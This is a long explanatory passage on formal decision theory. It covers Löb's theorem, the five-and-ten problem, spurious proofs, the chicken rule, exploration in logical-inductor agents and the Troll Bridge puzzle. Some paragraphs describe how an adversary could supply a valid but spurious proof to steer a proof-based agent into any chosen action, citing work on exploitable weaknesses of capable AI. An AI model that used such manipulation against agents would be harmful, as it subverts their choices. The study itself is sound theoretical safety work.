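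Another commenter points out that the Bomb case doesn't specify what the simulation saw. If it saw no bomb, an agent who takes Left whenever it looks empty will see a bomb only if the predictor has made a mistake. She can take Right in that case without affecting the prediction, so UDT recommends Right. If the simulation did see a bomb, she can't tell whether she is the simulation or the real person. UDT then recommends Left, because her answer also determines what the simulation does. The commenter concedes that someone who cares only about herself could reasonably take Right, since a simulation has nothing to lose and a real person would burn if she took Left.

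MacAskill prefers to assess actions and dispositions separately. On his view, it may be rational to become someone who would take one box, even if taking both is the rational act once the boxes are there. *Reframing LessWrong-Style Decision Theory as Commitment* (2026) explains FDT's recommendations as cooperation with one's past self, and suggests that this makes them seem less absurd. Neither account makes Left safe in the sense used for the walker and the driver, because taking it kills the agent in the situation she is actually in. An action can therefore be part of a good policy without being safe.

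MacAskill also objects that FDT's advice seems to depend on how the predictor works. A predictor might forecast choices from the fact that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, without running anything like the chooser's decision procedure. FDT would then seem to treat the forecast as a mere correlation and recommend taking both boxes, although people who favour one box usually don't care how the predictor makes its forecast. Demski replies that taking both boxes may be right when the prediction is that crude. He agrees that nobody has a satisfactory account of what would follow if a decision procedure gave an answer that it does not in fact give. Agents that try to work this out by proof can accept wrong statements about an action, called spurious counterfactuals, because of what they believe about their own choice.

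## Löb's theorem and the five-and-ten problem

An agent that reasons by proof can learn what it will do without a predictor, by examining its own source code and proving which action it will take. An agent that acts on such proofs can end up taking an action only because it has proved that it will, even though a valid proof from true premises, unlike a predictor, cannot be wrong. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 explains why.

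### Provability

A formal system consists of axioms, which are accepted without proof, and rules for deriving new statements from earlier ones. A proof is a list of statements in which each line is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule, so a computer can check it. The standard example of a formal system is Peano arithmetic, which is used to prove facts about the whole numbers.

Peano arithmetic can also express facts about its own proofs. Logicians give every statement and every proof a code number, much as a computer stores text as numbers. "P has a proof" then becomes the claim that some number codes a proof of P, which logicians write as □P. They can code computer programs in the same way, so Peano arithmetic can prove facts about what a program will output.

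P and □P are different claims. If P is "this program outputs 5", then □P is "there is a proof that this program outputs 5".

A sound system proves only truths, so for every P, if P is provable in the system, then P is true. In symbols, this is □P → P, where □P means "P is provable" and the arrow means "if ... then". According to Löb's theorem, if a system such as Peano arithmetic proves □P → P, it also proves P.

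*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) illustrates this with the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture. If the system could prove the statement "if the Riemann hypothesis is provable, then it is true", then by Löb's theorem it could also prove the hypothesis itself, even if the hypothesis were false. The statement sounds very cautious, and someone who has no idea whether the hypothesis is true may still want to make it.

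### The proof of Löb's theorem

The proof uses a sentence S that means "if this sentence is provable, then P". Arithmetic has no word for "this", so logicians construct S from code numbers. They start with a formula that has a blank for a number *n*: "if filling the blank in formula number *n* with *n* gives a provable sentence, then P". They then fill the blank with this formula's own code number to get S. S refers to the sentence produced by that same substitution, which is S itself.

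Bailitis lists four facts about provability that are enough to derive the theorem:

- **Necessitation:** if the system proves X, it also proves □X.
- **Distribution:** the system proves that if X → Y is provable and X is provable, then Y is provable.
- **Internal necessitation:** the system proves □X → □□X.
- **Fixed points:** for any P, there is a sentence S such that the system proves that S is equivalent to □S → P.

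Now assume that the system proves □P → P. It can then prove each of these lines (the double arrow means "is equivalent to"):

| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | S ↔ (□S → P) | Fixed points |
| 2 | □(S → (□S → P)) | Necessitation, from the left-to-right half of line 1 |
| 3 | □S → □(□S → P) | Distribution, from line 2 |
| 4 | □S → (□□S → □P) | Distribution, from line 3 |
| 5 | □S → □□S | Internal necessitation |
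| 6 | □S → □P | Lines 4 and 5 |
| 7 | □P → P | The assumption |
| 8 | □S → P | Lines 6 and 7 |
| 9 | S | Line 8 is the right-hand side of line 1 |
| 10 | □S | Necessitation, from line 9 |
| 11 | P | Lines 8 and 10 |

The first six lines hold for any P and show only that if S is provable, P is too. Line 7 introduces the assumption, which makes it possible to derive line 8. Line 8 is what S means, so the system has proved S, and P follows. The argument never assumes that P is true or provable.

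### An agent that obeys proofs about itself

Consider an agent that searches for a proof that it will do *a*. If it finds one, it does *a*, and otherwise it does something else. Suppose for now that its search has no length limit. Let P be "this agent does *a*".

1. If P has a proof, the search will find it, and the agent will do *a*.
2. The system can establish step 1 from the agent's source code, so it proves □P → P.
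3. By Löb's theorem, the system proves P.
4. The search therefore finds a proof of P, and the agent does *a*.

Without Löb's theorem, two outcomes would seem possible. The agent might find a proof that it will do *a* and then do *a*, which makes the proof correct. Or it might find no proof and do something else, which is consistent with there being no proof. Similarly, any path would have been a fixed point for the hiker in the marsh, and her predictor determined which one she took. Löb's theorem rules out the second outcome for the proof-obeying agent.

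The derivation works for any action *a*. If *a* is stepping into the road, the proof still holds, and it never mentions traffic. An agent that accepts proofs of what it will do can therefore be led to take any action, whether someone else presents the proof or the agent finds it alone. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (Casper, 2020) lists this weakness among those an adversary could exploit in a highly capable AI system.

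The agent needs □P → P for only one statement P, and its own code guarantees that a proof of P would make P true. Some participants in forum discussions have objected that the agent has no right to this conditional, because a consistent system cannot prove that all its theorems are true, but the agent doesn't need to trust its proofs in general.

### When the argument works

It isn't enough for □P → P to be true. The system must be able to prove it, and for some actions it can't.

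Suppose the hiker is now a program. It first looks for a proof that it will take the left path, and takes that path if such a proof exists. Otherwise it looks for a proof that it will take the middle path, and does the same. If neither proof exists, it goes home. (To keep an endless search for one proof from blocking the next, suppose the program can consult an oracle that correctly reports whether any given statement is provable.)

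The source code implies that if it is provable that the program goes left, the program goes left. By Löb's theorem, the program therefore goes left. The same argument fails for the middle path because the code implies only that the program takes that path if it is provable that it does and it is not provable that the program goes left. If the programmer swaps the two checks, the program takes the middle path instead.

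If the system could prove the premise for both paths, then by Löb's theorem it could prove both that the program goes left and that it takes the middle path, which is a contradiction because the program can take only one. Casper similarly argues that if an agent can prove its actions exclude each other, it will obey only one such proof, so the argument for another action fails. The reasoning can therefore license any action in the sense that, for any action, one can write a program or set up a situation in which the agent takes it for this reason.

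The setup alone may be enough to produce a bad choice, as *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* shows. Its agent receives a proof from outside and checks it. If the proof validly shows that some action is best in the current situation, the agent takes that action. Otherwise, it solves the problem itself. In the post, a malicious proof searcher supplies a proof that leads the agent to a bad choice, and the agent's check doesn't prevent this because the proof is valid.

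The same trick is easier to follow with an agent that takes an action whenever it is given a valid proof that it will. An adversary who wants it to go left writes a searcher that looks for a proof of "the agent goes left when this searcher supplies its proofs" and gives the agent any proof it finds. Together, the searcher and the agent work like a single program that goes left if it finds a proof that it will, so the premise of Löb's theorem is provable from their combined source code. An adversary who prefers the middle path writes a different searcher. The two results do not conflict, because each describes what the agent does with a different searcher.

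### The formal five-and-ten problem

Few people would deliberately build an agent to obey proofs about its own behaviour, but a more sensible design can fail in the same way. An agent with this design looks for proofs of what each action leads to and then chooses the best action. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) credits Vladimir Slepnev with proposing such an agent in 2011 as a precise model of updateless decision theory.

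Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give a simple example with two programs, each of which can refer to the other's source code:

- **The universe** pays 5 if the agent takes the $5 and 10 if it takes the $10.
- **The agent** spends some time searching for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the 5, I get *x*, and if I take the 10, I get *y*", where *x* and *y* can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof of a statement in which *x* is greater than *y*, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10.

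One would expect the agent to find no such proof and take the 10. But let P be the statement "if I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0".

1. Suppose P is provable. If the agent searches for long enough, it finds a proof. Since 5 is greater than 0, it takes the 5.
2. The universe then pays 5, so the first half of P is true.
3. The agent does not take the 10, so the second half of P has a false "if" clause and also counts as true.
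4. So if P is provable, P is true. Steps 1 to 3 use only the source code of the two programs, so the system proves □P → P.
5. By Löb's theorem, P is provable. The agent finds a proof and takes the 5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The agent rejects the 10 because it has proved that taking it would pay nothing, and the statement it proved is true only because the agent rejects the 10.

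The agent is similar to the proof-obeying one. If it took the 10, it would get 10, so the second half of P would be false. Given the universe's source code, P is therefore true exactly when the agent takes the 5. A proof of P amounts to a proof that the agent will take the 5, and the agent is programmed to take the 5 when it finds a proof of P.

More thinking doesn't correct the mistake, since a longer search is more likely to find the spurious proof. Experience doesn't correct it either, because the agent takes the 5, receives 5 as P implies, and never sees what it would have received for taking the 10.

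In the replies to the forum post *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, one participant objects that "I am a money-optimizer" is an empirical claim. An agent that takes $5 when it could have had $10 can notice this and conclude that it is not a money-optimizer. This is a good reply to the informal argument, in which the agent starts from that belief about itself. The formal agent has no such belief to give up, because it reasons from its actual source code and everything it proves about its own behaviour is correct.

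### Why "if" does not mean "what would happen if"

The fault lies in using the conditional of elementary logic, called material implication, to compare actions. Once the agent takes the 5, every conditional of this kind that begins "if I take the 10" is true:

| Statement, when the agent takes the 5 | As a material conditional | As a claim about what would happen |
|---|---|---|
| If it takes the 5, it gets 5 | True | True |
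| If it takes the 10, it gets 10 | True | True |
| If it takes the 10, it gets 0 | True | False |
| If it takes the 10, it gets a million | True | False |

The last three statements conflict as claims about what would happen, since the agent can't get three different amounts for the same action. They don't conflict as material conditionals, because together they imply only that the agent does not take the 10. An agent that compares its options using material conditionals may therefore rely on one that is true only because the agent doesn't take that action, whatever amount the action would yield.

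One can fill in the right-hand column by running the universe with a different agent that takes the 10, in which case the universe pays 10. Benson-Tilsen points out that his agent could search for proofs about such replacements, and would then evaluate its actions correctly. He studies agents that reason about themselves because he is interested in agents that can use logic to recognize other copies of themselves. An agent and a twin running the same program elsewhere in the universe always make the same choice, but replacing only the agent shows what would happen if they chose differently.

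Demski and Garrabrant add that swapping in another agent requires first dividing the world into an agent and everything else. The person who sets the problem can do that from outside, but the agent is part of the world it reasons about, and it doesn't observe how the rest of that world would respond to an action it never takes.

People seem to avoid this problem. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone who knows that she will take the $10 and wonders what would happen if she took the $5. She might conclude, oddly, that she would have to be blind. This is harmless because she still sees that the $5 is worse and takes the $10. The formal agent's absurd belief is about the $10, the option it should have taken, so the belief keeps it from taking the $10 and discovering its mistake.

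Demski and Garrabrant argue that giving the agent a little doubt about its situation or its hardware often doesn't help. An agent that is 95% confident that it faces the five-and-ten problem can still go through the same spurious proof for the 95% case.

### The car that takes the slow road

A parable posted on LessWrong tells the same story about an autonomous car. A fast route would get its passenger to her destination at 1 pm, and a slow route would get her there at 2 pm. The car has an accurate map and an accurate model of its own program, which works as follows:

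1. List every statement of the form "if I take the fast route, I arrive at this time, and if I take the slow route, I arrive at that time", using the times 1 pm, 2 pm and 3 pm. There are nine.
2. Shuffle the list.
3. For each statement in turn, search for a proof of up to a million characters.
4. When a proof turns up, stop and take the route with the earlier arrival time in that statement.

The first statement on the shuffled list happens to be "if I take the fast route, I arrive at 3 pm, and if I take the slow route, I arrive at 2 pm". The car considers what would follow if this statement had a proof. Its program would find the proof, stop, and choose the slow route, because 2 pm is earlier than 3 pm. The car would then arrive at 2 pm, as stated. The claim about 3 pm would also be true, as a material conditional, because the car wouldn't take the fast route. So if the statement had a proof,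 it would be true. The parable then uses Löb's theorem to conclude that the statement does have a proof, so the car finds one and takes the slow route.

Most of the nine statements could not come true this way. For example, a proof of "fast at 3 pm, slow at 1 pm" would also send the car down the slow route, but the car would arrive at 2 pm, making the statement false. Leaving aside statements that give both routes the same time, only three would come true if the car acted on them. Two of these, the correct one and "fast at 1 pm, slow at 3 pm", send the car down the fast route. The second is wrong about the slow route, but the car still makes the right choice.

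The car's map contains everything it needs to compare the routes, so it could have looked up both arrival times and picked the earlier one. According to the parable, its designers may have wanted it to consider its own driving as well, since a car that turns right very slowly should prefer a route with few right turns. This is a good reason for the car to examine how it drives, but not to let its estimate of the fast route depend on which route it will choose.

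### Searches with a length limit

The car searches only proofs of up to a million characters, but Löb's theorem, as stated so far, concerns proofs of any length. A proof might exist but be too long for the car to find. Any real program has such a limit, so the problem may affect only imaginary agents.

A limit on proof length changes the premise. If an agent considers only proofs of up to *k* characters, its source code supports only "if P has a proof of at most *k* characters, then P". For any one fixed limit, this premise is very weak. A consistent system can prove it for any statement, even 0 = 1, by checking that no text of up to *k* characters is a proof of 0 = 1. The premise therefore can't be enough to make P provable.

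Critch's version of the theorem therefore deals with a family of statements, one for each limit. Let p(k) be "the agent with limit *k* does *a*". Suppose the system has a single proof that, for every *k*, if p(k) has a proof of at most *k* characters, then p(k) is true. Then p(k) is true for every *k* above some threshold, and the system can prove this.

The proof-obeying agent meets this condition because its program works the same way for every limit. When the limit is above the threshold, the agent does *a*. It does *a* only after finding a proof within its limit, so such a proof must exist.

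Critch proves the theorem with essentially the same steps as before, but counts how many characters each one takes. For example, a proof of X → Y and a proof of X can be combined into a proof of Y whose length is the sum of theirs plus a constant. He allows fewer characters for proofs of the self-referring sentence S than for proofs of P, which leaves room for the steps between them.

This works because the required proofs grow slowly as the limit rises. Most of the reasoning is the same for every limit, and applying it to a particular limit mainly adds the digits needed to write that number. Raising the limit from a million to a billion characters gives the search a thousand times as much room, but the number grows only from 20 binary digits to 30. Critch's theorem also holds for limits that grow much more slowly than *k*. He expects that, in proof systems designed for easy checking, any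 limit that grows faster than the logarithm of *k* would be enough.

The same argument applies to the five-and-ten agent. If its limit is too small for it to find any proofs, it takes the 10 by default. Above some threshold, it takes the 5, so giving it more computing power can leave it with less money.

Critch proves that a threshold exists but doesn't give its value, so the theorem doesn't show that a million characters is enough for the car. The length limit might save this car, but its designers couldn't rely on that if they later raised the limit.

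Critch's own example, which has a better outcome, uses the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. A program called FairBot reads its opponent's source code and cooperates if it finds a proof, within its length limit, that the opponent will cooperate with it. Otherwise it defects.

When FairBot plays a copy of itself, both programs cooperate if their search limits are large enough. If there is a short enough proof that FairBot cooperates with its copy, then FairBot cooperates with its copy, and the bounded version of Löb's theorem then implies that it does cooperate. This is surprising because each program seems to be waiting for the other, so one would expect both searches to fail and both programs to defect. Critch reports that of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists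 he asked, none gave the right answer with a valid argument.

FairBot's reasoning is as self-fulfilling as the five-and-ten agent's, but FairBot looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate, which is what makes cooperating safe. If the opponent is going to defect, a sound system contains no such proof, so FairBot defects too. The five-and-ten agent lacks this protection because it can find a proof that leads it to take the 5 even though the 10 is worth more.

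### Provable statements and the proofs an agent finds

*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* raises a different objection, to the claim that the agent will take the 5 if P is provable. Suppose the agent stops at the first proof that ranks its options. Even if P is provable, the agent might first find a proof of "if I take the 5, I get 0, and if I take the 10, I get 10", then stop and take the 10. To establish □P → P, the agent would have to prove that no such proof comes before the proof of P, and the post argues that it can't.

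The post considers getting around this with an agent that looks only for a proof of P. The premise would then hold, but the result would be uninteresting, because the programmer would have built the agent to take either the 5 or nothing.

Demski and Garrabrant's agent fits neither description. It considers all nine combinations of *x* and *y*, so it isn't looking for one arbitrary statement. But a proof that favours the 10 doesn't stop its search, and it takes the 5 if it finds a proof that favours the 5 at any point in the time allowed. The step from "P is provable" to "the agent takes the 5" is therefore valid for this program if the search is long enough.

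The objection is still partly right, and Demski and Garrabrant admit that they "slightly cheated". Their program treats the two options differently, since it takes the 5 if it finds a suitable proof and the 10 if it finds none. They also consider a fairer agent that accepts any proof about the payoffs of its actions and then takes the better action. If this agent tries short proofs first, it takes the 10, because the correct payoffs are easy to prove.

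This protection depends on the universe being simple. Suppose the universe pays the same amounts but runs a long calculation first. A correct proof of the payoffs then has to follow the calculation, while a spurious proof can skip it and doesn't get much longer, so the shortest proof may be spurious.

Benson-Tilsen examines how the result depends on the order of the search. For each action, his agent goes through the possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first one it can prove. It then takes the action with the highest recorded payoff. It has an oracle that correctly reports whether a statement is provable, so it never misses a proof.

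Suppose the agent first checks a payoff of 5 for the 5 and a payoff of 0 for the 10. If it is provable that the agent won't take the 10, then "if I take the 10, I get 0" is provable too. The agent then records 0 for the 10 and 5 for the 5, and takes the 5. So if it is provable that the agent won't take the 10, it won't take the 10. By Löb's theorem, it is provable that the agent won't take the 10, so the agent takes the 5.

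If the first payoff the agent checks for taking the 10 is 10, it can prove that payoff at once. It then records 10 and takes the 10, without considering the spurious statement that taking the 10 yields 0.

With possible payoffs of 0, 5 and 10, there are nine ways to choose which payoff the agent checks first for each action. If the agent breaks ties in favour of the 10, Benson-Tilsen's theorem implies that it takes the 5 in two of these cases, when it first checks a payoff of 0 for taking the 10 and a payoff of either 5 or 10 for taking the 5. It takes the 10 in the other seven. The forum post is therefore right that we can't assume the agent will find a given proof just because it exists. But for some search orders the agent can prove everything the argument needs, and then it takes the 5, even though the money on offer is the same in all nine cases.

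## Acting against predictions and trying other actions

The five-and-ten agent turns down the $10 because it can prove that it won't take it. One remedy is to build an agent that can never prove it won't take a given action. Another is to have the agent try every action occasionally to learn what each one pays. Both remedies work on the five-and-ten problem, but they have drawbacks, and in a puzzle called Troll Bridge they lead an agent to refuse a safe action.

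### The chicken rule

Vladimir Nesov worked out the first remedy in 2011. Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) builds it into an agent that can ask an oracle whether any given statement is provable. The agent follows three steps:

1. If the system proves that the agent will not take some action, take that action immediately.
2. Otherwise, find for each action a payoff for which the system proves "if I take this action, I get this payoff".
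3. Take the action with the highest payoff.

Step 1 is the chicken rule, which Slepnev calls playing chicken with the universe. It sounds reckless, but if the system is sound, the agent never has to act on it. In the five-and-ten problem, the reasoning is as follows:

1. Suppose the system proves "I will not take the 10".
2. The oracle reports this, and the agent takes the 10 because of the rule.
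3. The system has therefore proved something false.
4. So a sound system does not prove "I will not take the 10".

The same argument applies to the 5. The system can't prove "I will take the 10" either, because that would imply that the agent won't take the 5.

The spurious payoffs then disappear. The system proves "if I take the 10, I get 10" from the universe's source code alone. If it also proved "if I take the 10, I get 0", it could combine the two statements to prove that the agent doesn't take the 10, which it can't prove. So the agent finds only the correct payoffs and takes the 10. "If I take the 5, I get a million" is still true as a material conditional, but the system can't prove it, so the agent never uses it.

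Some readers have found it odd that an agent could act against its own program. In the discussion of Demski and Garrabrant's *Decision Theory* (2018), Nesov answers that the program specifies a response to every result its self-examination might give. A programmer can pair the result "I take the 5" with taking the 10, and a correct examination can then never give that result. Bob, the rebellious test subject, behaves in much the same way, except that his predictor has to announce a prediction and is therefore wrong, whereas a formal system can leave the agent's action undecided.

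The chicken rule is harmless only while nothing triggers it. Suppose the walker is a program with this rule, and its designers add the predictor's announcements to its axioms. If the predictor announces that the program will stay on the kerb, the program proves that it won't cross, so the rule makes it step into the road without looking.

### Ways around the rule

Benson-Tilsen has reservations about the chicken rule because it seems to make the agent sabotage its own self-knowledge, and because it isn't clear that an agent able to edit its own program would keep it. He still concludes that his own agents, which check the possible payoffs of each action in a fixed order, need an equivalent rule: check the highest possible payoff first for every action. If such an agent can prove that it won't take an action, it will then record the highest payoff for that action, so the proof can't make the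 action look bad. He argues that no other order guarantees the best choice when the designer knows the possible payoffs but not which action yields each one.

Real programs have no oracle, and an agent with a length limit needs to search for longer proofs about its own choice than about payoffs. A spurious proof that the 10 pays 0 can be combined with the correct proof that it pays 10 to prove that the agent won't take the 10, and this combined proof is slightly longer than the other two together. If the agent's first search is too short to find the combined proof, the agent can then find the spurious one and act on it. The risk is greatest when a long calculation makes the correct proof long, as in the earlier example.

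Slepnev used an oracle partly to avoid choosing a limit, which the universe's program does not determine. Readers of *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* suggested a different test, which counts a conditional as spurious if its shortest proof works by proving that its "if" clause is false. Slepnev replied that he could defeat this test by altering the formal system to make some proofs longer than others.

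An incomplete search can also miss a proof whose conclusion is worded differently. In the discussion of *Decision Theory*, Garrabrant imagines a theorem prover that never proves "I take the 5" but does prove "I take the 5 and 1 + 1 = 2". An agent that checks only for the first statement could then use the second to complete the Löbian argument.

The forum post *two issues with playing chicken with the universe* describes two similar ways around the rule. In the first, an agent always pictures the number it is about to choose and never pictures a number at any other time. Brain scans show that it will picture a 5. If it chose the 10, it would also picture a 10, which is impossible. One can then prove that the 10 pays any amount, because anything follows from an impossibility. In the second, a perfect predictor's forecast replaces the mental picture. According to the post, the rule doesn't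 help in either case because the agent proves something about a sign of its choice rather than the choice itself.

This objection fails for an agent with an oracle. "I will picture a 5", "if I choose the 10, I will picture a 10" and "I never picture both" together imply "I will not choose the 10". The oracle would report that this conclusion is provable, and the agent would then choose the 10. The objection does apply to agents that check only for explicit statements about their own actions. The post also calls the rule a hack because it specifies which contradiction to avoid without explaining what a counterfactual is, and adding an oracle doesn't fix that.

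The chicken rule doesn't protect an agent that accepts proofs from others without applying the rule to them. The agent in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* acts on any valid proof that an action is best. In a comment on it, Nesov attributes the danger to the malicious searcher ignoring the natural proof and accepting only the spurious one, and to the agent acting on whatever the searcher finds. With an oracle and the chicken rule, the agent would be safe from this attack. A proof that the 5 is best would imply that the agent won't take the 10, so the agent would take the 10 and make the proof's conclusion false. A sound system therefore contains no such proof for the searcher to find.

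### Learning about actions by taking them

Agents that learn from experience can also get stuck taking the 5. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* studies this in agents that use logical inductors. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, including ones that nobody has yet proved or refuted, and revises them as more proofs arrive. It works like a market in which simple programs called traders bet on statements, and the prices serve as probabilities. An agent can use these prices to estimate each action's payoff, then take the action with the highest estimate.

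The first obstacle is that the agent cannot observe the results of actions it doesn't take. Suppose one trader starts with most of the money in the market. It bets that the agent will get 5 if the agent takes the 5, and less if the agent takes the 10. The trader is rich enough to set the prices, so the agent takes the 5. The first bet is correct, and the second is void because the agent didn't take the 10, so the trader loses nothing and can make the same bets in the next round.

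The proposed fix is exploration, where the agent takes each action with some small probability ε, regardless of its estimates. If ε is 1%, the agent takes the 10 in about ten of every thousand rounds. Each time, the trader's second bet counts and the trader loses money. According to the post, the agent eventually takes the 10 on all but a fraction ε of rounds.

A commenter asked whether it would be enough to make the market always give each action a probability of at least ε. Another replied that it would not, because the trader loses money only if the agent takes the 10, not if the agent is merely expected to possibly take it.

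Garrabrant makes the same distinction in reply to a participant who thought that a little uncertainty could solve the five-and-ten problem. The participant's agent chooses a nonzero probability for each option. Suppose the minimum probability is 1%, and the agent finds a proof that the 5 pays 5 and the 10 pays 0. It then takes the 5 with probability 99%, and the proof implies an average payoff of 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 0 = 4.95. But the actual average payoff is 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 10 = 5.05. Acting on the proof would make it false, so Löb's theorem gives no reason to expect such a proof.

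Garrabrant answers that this is exploration, since the agent actually takes the 10 one time in a hundred. If its program always took the 5 and the agent were only uncertain about its choice, its 1% probability of taking the 10 would be unjustified, and it would learn nothing about the 10.

The participant then explained that ε was meant to be infinitely small, so that the agent would never explore. Garrabrant replied that this gives the agent a ready-made causal counterfactual. The designer supplies private random bits, promises that they affect only the action, and lets the agent reason about the case where they select the 10. This is close to Pearl's method of setting the choice by hand, and it works only if the designer has correctly separated the agent from its surroundings.

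He shows how that separation can go wrong with two identical programs that each choose between the 5 and the 10, and get nothing if their choices differ. Each program ignores proofs about its own choice. It can prove that the two always match, which makes the 10 the better option. By Löb's theorem, it can also prove that its twin takes the 5, which makes the 10 worthless. Garrabrant supposes that the program takes the 5 when its proofs conflict, so both take the 5, and the proof about the twin is correct. The participant replied that if both programs had random bits, neither could prove that they would match.

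### The costs of exploring

An exploratory action may itself be unsafe. If the walker explores by stepping out without looking on 1% of 10,000 visits to the kerb, she makes 100 blind crossings. On the earlier figures, she steps in front of a vehicle on about 30 of them. Garrabrant points out that an agent can't start over and will sometimes explore an action it can't undo, such as switching itself off. An agent that could simulate other outcomes of its random choices might explore almost entirely in simulation, but it would have to assume that its environment doesn't also respond to what it does in those simulations.

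Exploration can also mislead an agent, because a random action may have different consequences from the same action taken deliberately. The walker can't learn how safe it is to cross after looking by crossing without looking, so she has to keep separate records of the two.

Separate records don't help when the difference lies in what others expect. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes an agent that gets a large bonus for being predicted to take the 5. Suppose the bonus is 100 times the probability a predictor assigns to the agent taking the 5, and the predictor has the same beliefs as the agent. Neither knows in advance when the agent will explore.

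| What the agent usually does (99% of rounds) | Payoff when it takes the 5 | Payoff when it takes the 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the 5 | 5 + 99 = 104 | 10 + 99 = 109 |
| Takes the 10 | 5 + 1 = 6 | 10 + 1 = 11 |

In both rows, the agent finds that taking the 10 earns it 5 more, so it learns to take the 10 and usually earns 11, when it could usually have earned 104. Its exploration never reveals how much it loses by becoming an agent that takes the 10, because the predictor doesn't foresee the individual random choices. The post says that, for the same reason, such an agent learns to defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent that tries to imitate it.

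In a comment on his proof-searcher post, Slepnev raises a related difficulty for Newcomb's problem, where the predictor runs a copy of the agent. If the agent and the copy share a source of randomness, the designer has in effect told the agent where its copy is. If their sources are independent, the agent learns nothing about what the copy does by choosing randomly.

The second obstacle concerns facts the agent has already worked out. Suppose the agent knows the answer to a yes-or-no question, and a much more powerful predictor gives each answer a probability of one half. If the answer is yes, the agent gets a bonus of 100 provided the predictor expects it to take the 5 when the answer is no. An agent that always takes the 10 averages 10. An agent that takes the 5 on "no" and the 10 on "yes" averages (5 + 110) / 2 = 57.5.

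The logical-inductor agent nevertheless learns to take the 10 every time. When the answer is no, there is no bonus to win, and when the answer is yes, the agent can no longer affect what it would have done if the answer had been no. Updateless decision theory handles such cases by using the agent's earlier probabilities. But a logical inductor has no fixed starting beliefs to return to, and the post offers no way to combine updateless decision theory with logical induction. The post compares the problem to poker, and to keeping a secret by behaving as one would with no secret to keep.

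### Troll Bridge

Abram Demski's *Troll Bridge*, which credits its results to Sam Eisenstat, describes a proof-based agent that can cross a bridge or stay off it. The agent gets 0 for staying off, 10 for crossing safely, and −10 if a troll blows up the bridge as it crosses. The troll does this only if the agent crosses for a dumb reason, which in the first version means crossing when Peano arithmetic, the system the agent reasons with, is inconsistent.

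The agent takes the action with the highest payoff it can prove. Let L be the statement "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".

1. Suppose L is provable, and suppose the agent crosses.
2. From its source code, the agent crosses only if it has proved that crossing pays 10 or 0.
3. There are then proofs of two different payoffs for crossing, which together prove that the agent doesn't cross.
4. The system can also prove from the source code that the agent does cross, so the system is inconsistent.
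5. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
6. So if L is provable, L is true. The system can prove this, and by Löb's theorem it proves L.

The agent proves that crossing yields −10 and staying off yields 0, so it stays off. But if arithmetic is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians believe, the troll would do nothing to a simple program that always crosses, and that program would get 10.

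One commenter objected that the post applies Löb's theorem while still assuming that the agent crosses, which is not valid in general. The order of steps above avoids this problem because both suppositions end before the theorem is applied.

Demski objects to this agent's certainty that the bridge would blow up. He doesn't blame it for staying off the bridge, since it acts only on what it can prove and can't prove that arithmetic is consistent. In a second version, the mistaken certainty leaves the agent worse off. This agent uses probabilities, is certain of whatever is provable, and follows EDT with a chicken rule, which makes it cross if it gives crossing a probability of zero. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of that rule.

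If the agent were 99% sure that it would cross for a good reason, crossing would have an expected value of 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−10) = 9.8, so it should cross. But if it were provable that crossing yields −10, the agent would be certain of this, so only the chicken rule could make it cross, and the troll would then blow up the bridge. By Löb's theorem, it is therefore provable that crossing yields −10, so the agent doesn't cross. It wouldn't cross even if the explosion had a utility of only −0.000001, because it never weighs the risk.

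The walker's argument wrongly makes crossing look safe, while this one wrongly makes it look dangerous. The walker assumes that she acts well, so she concludes that if she crosses, the road must be clear. The agent concludes that it would cross only if its reasoning had failed, and therefore that if it crosses, the bridge must blow up. Both treat a hypothetical crossing as evidence about their own reasoning and use that evidence to decide whether crossing is safe.

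Random exploration doesn't let the agent learn that the bridge holds, because Demski counts crossing at random as another dumb reason and lets the troll punish it. He treats random exploration as related to the chicken rule. Between them he places two other rules, one that takes any action whose probability is zero and one that takes any action whose probability is below ε. The Löbian argument still works, because once it is provable that crossing yields a utility of −10, the agent can cross only by exploring or by the chicken rule.

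Demski says that an exploring agent with a logical inductor might cross for a long time, collecting 10 each time, before it finds the proof and stops, though he omits the details. An ordinary reinforcement learner, which doesn't reason about proofs, may also fail to learn to cross if the troll punishes its exploration. But if it starts out optimistic enough, it crosses and keeps crossing.

An agent without the chicken rule is open to spurious proofs like the one in the five-and-ten problem, but adding the rule opens it to the Troll Bridge argument. Demski considers such spurious proofs much more common.

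### Replies to the Troll Bridge argument

Some readers think the agent reasons correctly. One commenter on *Troll Bridge* restates the agent's argument roughly as follows: if the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, so it must have proved that it is consistent. Only an inconsistent system can prove its own consistency, so the bridge will blow up.

Demski compares this to a chess player who sees that moving her queen into danger would force checkmate in four moves. She reasons that only poor players put their queens in danger and that a poor player would bungle the checkmate, so she concludes that she shouldn't make the move. She should work out where the move leads before judging whether it is foolish.

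The commenter answered that a player whose skill varies from day to day may sensibly treat a foolish-looking move as evidence that she will play badly afterwards. Demski conceded this, but he still thinks the inference is circular if the move looks foolish only because she expects to play badly after it. He also allowed that the proof-based agent may be reasoning sensibly, since it never takes risks. That defense does not apply to the agent that uses probabilities, because it could cross as a calculated risk. This distinction seems right, since the Löbian argument itself is that agent's only reason to expect an explosion.

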